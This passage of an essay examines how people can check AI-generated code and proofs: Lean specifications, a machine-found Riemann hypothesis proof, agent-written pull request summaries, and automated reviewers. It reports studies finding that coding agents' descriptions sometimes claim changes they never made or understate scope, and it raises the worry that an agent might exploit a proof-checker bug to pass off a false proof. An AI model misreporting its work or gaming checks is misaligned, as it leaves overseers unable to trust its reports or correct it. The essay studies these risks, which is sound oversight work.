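A second model could translate a compact program into a readable one on request. The person would then be reading the translation while the computer ran the original. Tests could compare the two, but the reader wouldn't be able to see any difference that the tests missed.

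### Reading the specification instead of the program

A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. The theorem can be about a program. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, the claim that `f` charges the right fine could look like this:

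```lean
theorem fine_is_correct (daysLate : Nat) :
    f daysLate = min ((daysLate - 3) * 25) 1000
```

The theorem covers every possible number of days, while the library's tests cover five. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to read the proof or `f`.

Somebody still needs to read the theorem, which is code with its own conventions. `Nat` means the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for these numbers. A reader who didn't know this might think the library pays people who are two days late. If the theorem's author had misread the policy on grace periods, the proof would guarantee the wrong fine.

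For a function this small, the specification is about as long as the program, so reading the specification instead saves little effort. It saves more when a task is easier to describe than to carry out. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in order, and that description stays short however complex the program is.

Few programs get a complete specification. Gros and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which a code generator attaches specific claims to its program, such as that it won't access any files, and the operating system enforces them. They cite proof-carrying code, an idea from 1997, as a precedent. People could read a handful of such claims quickly and learn some things the program can't do, but they wouldn't learn whether its results are correct, for example whether it charges the right fine.

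### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

The most extreme example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

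The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
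4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Only the first required people to understand the mathematics. Computers did the rest. One checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log that Sutherland (2026) published in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the twenty-odd lines that people still had to read, which state this theorem and some related ones. Small details in them matter. Two of the related statements would be false if they used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so nobody had to vet it from scratch in a day, but a new business program rarely comes with definitions that experts have already agreed on.

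A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discussed them in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, he says that around 38 of 290 theorems came with Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main results, but a reader who saw Lean files beside a paper could easily assume that it did.

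### What a shorter proof gave its readers

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It is about 76,000 lines long in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The compact edition had passed Rubinstein's checks by the following day.

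Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. The new version compiles in one or two hours on a 12-core computer, so many more people can check it. Only one of the original files had any comments, while the readable edition has extensive documentation and a navigation guide.

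The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, just as a descriptive name like `late_fine_cents` is longer than `f`. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting surplus code, but automatic tools could remove at most about 8% of it, and the reduced version never compiled. The proof became manageable only when Sernau's team restructured it.

None of this was needed to establish that the theorem is true, but mathematicians also wanted an explanation, and some had started on one before the shorter proof existed. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide, which still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument as 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The readable edition should make such work easier, but it is too new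 to know how much.

Mathematicians often want a proof to help them understand a result, whereas a library mainly needs its program to calculate fines correctly. But when the library changes its policy on fines, a person or an agent has to understand the program well enough to change it, and a proof that the old program was correct does not explain how to do that.

### Summaries and their errors

A summary is much easier to understand than a specification. A librarian who knows no Python could read "charges 25 cents for every day since the due date" and object that the grace period should stay free. But the summary has to describe the code accurately, which is why Gros and colleagues ask for faithful summaries.

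They add that a summariser's failures should ideally be anti-correlated with the code generator's, meaning that it should be especially reliable where the generator goes wrong. Suppose that 10% of programs contain a slip, such as multiplying by `days_late` where the agent meant `chargeable_days`, and that 10% of summaries are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 1% of programs will have both a slip and a wrong summary. If the errors are anti-correlated, fewer than 1% will. If the summariser is wrong about exactly those programs that contain a slip, 10% will. An agent that summarises its own work from its plan could come close to this worst case, because it would describe the fine it meant to charge.

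Agents already summarise their work in pull request descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 of these descriptions from the AIDev dataset. The score reflects whether a description's length suits the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentions are in the change, and whether its wording fits the kind of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions matched the code badly. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another coding agent.

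The researchers also read 432 requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% had generic or placeholder text.

The true rate of bad descriptions is probably somewhat higher than 1.7%, because the score found only 55% of the mismatches in a sample the researchers labelled by hand. The score can flag a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed, but it can't detect the kind of error that matters most here, such as a description that states the wrong rule for fines.

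Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly described requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, but Copilot accounts for much of that gap. It submitted 234 of the 406 badly described requests, and maintainers accepted only 8 of them. Some were probably unfinished work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and "work in progress" labels. Without Copilot, maintainers accepted 62% of the badly described requests and 82% of the others, so the low overall rate is weak evidence that reviewers usually catch false descriptions.

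Anyone who relies on a summary should therefore check its most important claims against the code. This is faster if the code has a line that computes `chargeable_days` than if the code looks like `f`.

### Automated reviewers

A team can also have a second model review the code, so that people read only its comments. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined the outcomes of 2,456 agent-written pull requests in AIDev that reviewers had commented on but not formally approved or rejected.

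| Who commented | Requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Agents and people | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

Human review may not have caused the gap of 23 percentage points in merge rates between agent-only and human-only review, because reviewers weren't assigned at random and maintainers are more likely to comment on changes they want. A request that interests nobody may get only automatic comments and then lapse. Consistent with this, requests with only agents' comments were twice as likely to still be open. Among requests that maintainers had merged or closed, the merge rates were 56% for agent-only review and 76% for human-only review.

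The merge rate is also a doubtful measure of a reviewer's quality. A reviewer who finds more serious faults should cause more rejections, so a low rate could be a good sign.

Chowdhury and colleagues think unhelpful comments are part of the problem. In 60% of the 98 pull requests that closed after agent-only review, at most about 30% of the comments were about a substantial issue, such as a crash or a security flaw. But they identified these issues by keyword and didn't analyse the merged pull requests in the same way, so it is unclear whether the comments made any difference. They also cite a large earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of people's comments but only 0.9–19.2% of review agents' comments.

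A fair test would randomly assign people or agents to pull requests with planted faults, and count the faults and false alarms each reported. It should include agents that review code from their own provider's models, because a model may miss its own mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues say this kind of review is common.

Even a good automated reviewer would leave some decisions to people. It could report that a borrower who is four days late owes 100 cents, but somebody who knows the library's policy has to say whether that is right.

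### Why keep source code that people can read?

Specifications leave things out. The theorem about fines covers every number of days late, but it doesn't specify whether days when the library is closed should count. The program has to either count those days or skip them, and someone reading that code may notice that nobody decided which. Gros and colleagues suggest that code generators could mark the parts of a program where the request left a choice open, which would give reviewers a short list of places to read.

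Tools also fail, including the ones that check proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that some people worried an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but he has not seen one do so without being asked.

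Lean's developers responded by supplying four more checkers with Lean, rather than asking people to read proofs, so a false proof would now have to get past several separate programs. One of them, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. This fallback doesn't depend on readable proofs, but it would be hard to copy for most software. Lean's checkers all test whether a proof is valid, which is precisely defined, whereas automated reviewers have to judge whether a change is good, and models with similar training may share blind spots.

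For ordinary programs, the remaining fallback is a person who can read the source. When Codex gets stuck, Lopopolo's engineers work out which tool, rule or document is missing and have Codex write the fix. If they stopped trusting Codex or lost access to it, they would have to read the code or rely on another model.

Good names alone would not let three engineers take over a million lines of code that nobody had read. Teams can concentrate on the code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as code that handles payments, permissions and deletion. Keeping that code readable should take little effort, since a formatter can restore the layout and models seem to benefit from clear names too. A team could test whether its engineers can manage without the agents by turning the agents off for a day and asking an engineer to repair a known fault.
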